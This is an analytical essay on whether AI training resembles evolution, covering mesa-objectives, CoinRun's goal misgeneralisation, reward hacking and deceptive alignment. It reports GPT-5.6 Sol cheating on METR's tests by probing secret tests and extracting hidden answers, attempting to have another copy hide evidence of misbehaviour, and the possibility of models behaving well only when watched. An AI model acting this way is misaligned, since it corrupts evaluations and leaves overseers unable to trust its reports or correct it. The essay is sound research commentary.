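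In this account, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Many systems have none. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so. Similarly, a network could be good at a task without searching, because training gave it many useful heuristics.

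Behaviour alone may not reveal whether an agent is planning or following habits. The CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level, but it might be planning a route there or just have a habit of moving right and dodging obstacles. Its movements and its predictions of reward also followed different proxies, which is some evidence against a single objective governing the whole network. CoinRun therefore shows that an agent can act competently towards the wrong goal, but it doesn't establish that the agent has a mesa-objective. The distinction matters because a system that searches could find ways of reaching its objective that never came up in training.

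Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with imaginary cleaning robots. One tries to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. Another tries to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, but in someone's home it may be easier to vacuum the soil out of a plant pot.

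Training may favour such proxies because they reduce the computation the system has to do. A child who avoids pain doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children 20 years later, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain these ideas, but they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof, and they don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

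### Genes and networks

Pope's main objection is that evolution and AI training change different things. Evolution changes genes, which help to build a brain with certain inherited rewards. The brain then learns from experience, and evolution never edits what it has learned. AI training directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Pope therefore thinks AI training is more like one person's learning than a species' evolution. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves noted part of this difference, observing that evolution has to specify a brain through the limited information DNA can carry.

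This is a strong objection to the analogy with biology. It also limits what we can infer about AI training from Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, because the simulated agents inherit a reward function and then learn from it. But it doesn't apply to CoinRun, where training adjusted the agent's network directly, with no genes in between, and the agent still learned to run past the coin.

Pope also argues that evolution couldn't have made people value genetic fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so none of them could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. This argument can't explain the CoinRun result either, because the coin was visible on the screen and the agent could have learned to seek it.

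The argument does point to a real difference between small agents and large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before developers train them on rewards. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus can define genetic fitness and list the traits people would want in a better dog. Training could therefore link such a model's behaviour to a concept of what its developers want, a concept that a CoinRun agent lacks. The essay acknowledges that a model can understand its developers' intentions without acting on them.

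Pope estimated in 2022 that about 60% of the relevant evidence comes from how individual people learn, 4% from evolution, and the rest from other sources, though he later gave much more weight to results from machine learning. He weighted individual learning above evolution partly because there are billions of people to study, while humans evolved only once. However, those people have similar brains and inherited rewards, so they are far from billions of independent tests. Other species also count as evidence on whether selection produces creatures that follow proxies, including the turtles and mayflies that follow misleading light.

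Animal learning is also more complicated than training on one reward. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a songbird that has to sing well and also decide how long to practise. If better singing always earned more reward, a poor singer would find practice unrewarding when it most needed to practise. Birds apparently solve this with separate signals: the part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that controls whether the bird practises gets more when it sounds worse. A system that learns everything from one reward could develop differently.

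### More feedback, and a new learner each time

Training also gives feedback far more often than evolution does. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes. Most of what the brain learned is lost at death, whereas an AI system keeps what it learns from one update to the next.

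Animals rely on proxies partly because reproduction comes too late and too rarely for them to learn from it. This matters less for AI systems that get frequent feedback during training. But more feedback can't show a system which of two goals is intended if both always earn the same reward, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun's training levels.

Pope's 2023 essay mainly addresses a separate claim, that AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly as human abilities did, but it includes another objection to the comparison of goals. People sometimes describe modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then deployed in another. Pope replies that people born today are new training runs, because they learn from birth in the modern world.

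That is a good point about values that people learn. It applies less to hatchling turtles, which crawl towards artificial lights before they have had a chance to learn what those lights are. It doesn't apply to CoinRun, where the researchers moved the coin after they had finished training the agents.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* questions whether new training runs are reassuring. If people's values depend so much on the conditions in which they learn, developers who train each new model with new data and methods may also get unexpected results.

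The two essays also disagree about how much we can learn from a past failure once we can explain it. Pope imagines a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers don't use landmines, so he thinks they can learn almost nothing from its accidents. The reply is that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, we would have taken that as a good sign for AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least a slightly bad sign.

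The reply works unless we are certain that Pope has found the whole cause. If landmines explain every explosion, a company without landmines has nothing to learn. CoinRun is a reason to doubt that the peculiarities of evolution are the whole cause, because the agent learned a wrong goal without having genes or losing its learning at each generation. CoinRun doesn't show how common such failures are in large models.

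### Training as breeding

*Selective breeding* compares AI training with dog breeding because developers can choose the training data and the reward, test the result and train it again. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Training should be even more precise than breeding, since it adjusts each connection in a network instead of waiting for a useful mutation. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) similarly argues that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures.

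This is a good objection to using natural selection to forecast how trained AI systems will behave. But the experimenters who bred simulated creatures had the same kind of control. Karl Sims chose both the simulated world and the score, but he could correct the score only after he had seen his tower-shaped creatures fall over. In CoinRun, too, researchers could easily fix the problem by moving the coin in some training levels once they knew that the agents might be ignoring it.

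Developers will find it harder to correct a mistake they can't see or one that matches their own beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. In Sorg's chess example, the reward for taking the opponent's queen reflects a belief that doing so helps win the game.

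*The Standard Analogy*, written as a dialogue, includes a more general objection. One speaker, Simplicia, rejects the idea that training for something can't produce it, because developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. This is a good answer to the claim that training never works. But the CoinRun agents also appeared to have learned the intended task, and their failure showed only after someone moved the coin.

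### Does a trained agent seek its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes a different assumption, that a system trained on reward will seek reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of the robot's network that produced this behaviour, such as those that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will not necessarily try to press it, because training never strengthened any tendency to do so.

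Turner uses the evolution analogy to argue that selection for reward need not produce agents that try to maximise reward, just as selection for reproductive success didn't produce creatures that try to maximise it. Selection for reward equally favours agents that pursue anything that always comes with the reward.

Turner's objection therefore fits the CoinRun result well. The agent pursued something that had accompanied reward in training. If it had been trying to maximise reward, it would have gone for the coin. The objection weakens the prediction that every trained system will eventually try to seize control of its own reward.

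The learning method also matters. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent's policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. The CoinRun agents learned this way. Sorg and colleagues' worm-eating bird instead predicted the results of its actions and chose the plan with the most reward, so it was designed to seek reward.

In a later post under his pen name, TurnTrout, he withdrew one of his arguments, that an agent would develop other motives before it knew anything about reward. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about seeking it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

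The same post separates two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, a system produces a high-scoring result in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In *reward optimisation*, it seeks the reward signal for its own sake and might rewrite the reward function. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking seen in language models is specification gaming.

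The motive behind an action is hard to identify. While working on a problem, a model may write "to get higher reward, I should do this." It might value reward, but it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean success, copying how people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

### A model that cheats on its tests

METR, a research organisation, tests AI models on software tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

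METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

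The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

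METR's tests were a bad way to score models, since a model could pass without doing the work METR wanted to measure. The test given to the program that deleted the files containing the correct answers had a similar flaw. But evolution had selected that program for its test score, whereas METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had trained it. We therefore can't tell from METR's results where the model's tendency to cheat came from.

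The model's training might have rewarded similar shortcuts, in which case the training score was faulty too. Or OpenAI might have rewarded only honest solutions and the model still learned to pass tests by any available means, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what behaviour was rewarded during training. METR also believes that its instructions and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some attempts may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules.

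OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its system card, a document describing the model and its risks, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Other behaviour in language models has a clearer cause, such as chatbots agreeing with a distressed user's delusions. *Selective breeding* attributes this to training that rewards models for being enjoyable to talk to. If that is right, the model is doing what its reward encourages, and the fault lies in the reward.

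Training on a flawed reward can also affect behaviour in situations that the training didn't cover. Turner describes *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. By his account, Claude almost never did so. The reward was deliberately easy to exploit, so the rare cases show the effects of a flawed reward spreading to new situations, not goal misgeneralisation.

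*Selective breeding* also mentions emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. It notes that people don't usually change so much in response to recent rewards. This is a reason to be careful when comparing AI training to human learning, as well as to evolution. When the narrow training rewards bad behaviour, the score is already faulty, and the wider change in behaviour is a further effect.

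### What small agents make easier to study

In a small experiment, researchers know the goal and can separate it from the alternatives, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Nobody can do this as cleanly for a language model, because its training involves many tasks and its developers may not have written down everything they want.

Researchers can also repeat a small experiment many times. Brown and Young compared 298 agents, while METR had a finished version of one model and a variant of it. In Kanagawa and Doya's first experiment, some runs produced a liking for movement and others a dislike of it, so someone who saw only one run could have reported either as the natural outcome. We don't know how much GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate would change if OpenAI trained it again from a different random start.

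However, repeating an experiment with small agents doesn't make them more like large ones. Training a thousand CoinRun agents would give a precise estimate of what that network learns in that game, but we couldn't infer from it what happens when a system starts with knowledge of language, people and computer programs. Such a system might learn the intended goal more easily, but it might also find exploits that no CoinRun agent could.

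### Knowing about one's own training

Most importantly, small agents usually have no model of their own training, which a system needs for the failure that Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In this failure, a system pursues a different objective from the one its developers are training it for, but behaves as they want because it expects them to change it otherwise.

They explain this with a robot in a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The robot has two training rounds and three later ones. If it goes to B during training, the developers change its objective and it never goes there again, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in all three later ones.

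Hiding a goal in this way requires three conditions. The system's objective has to extend beyond the next change to its network. It has to model the fact that training is selecting it for something, and have some model of what that is. And it has to predict that the threat of being changed will end. A CoinRun agent doesn't meet these conditions, so its failures are not evidence that a system would hide its goal.

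Large models may meet part of the second condition. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These findings are more worrying than an agent running past a coin, but they don't show that the model has a lasting objective and is protecting it from training.

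METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But methods that catch obvious cheating might miss careful cheating. METR shares this worry and says that if future models misbehave much less, they may have either become safer or learned to avoid detection.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms passed his speed test without knowing they were being tested, because selection had removed the ones that revealed their speed. A model could similarly come to behave well only under observation, without planning to deceive anyone, if its developers repeatedly trained away the misbehaviour they could see and left the rest.
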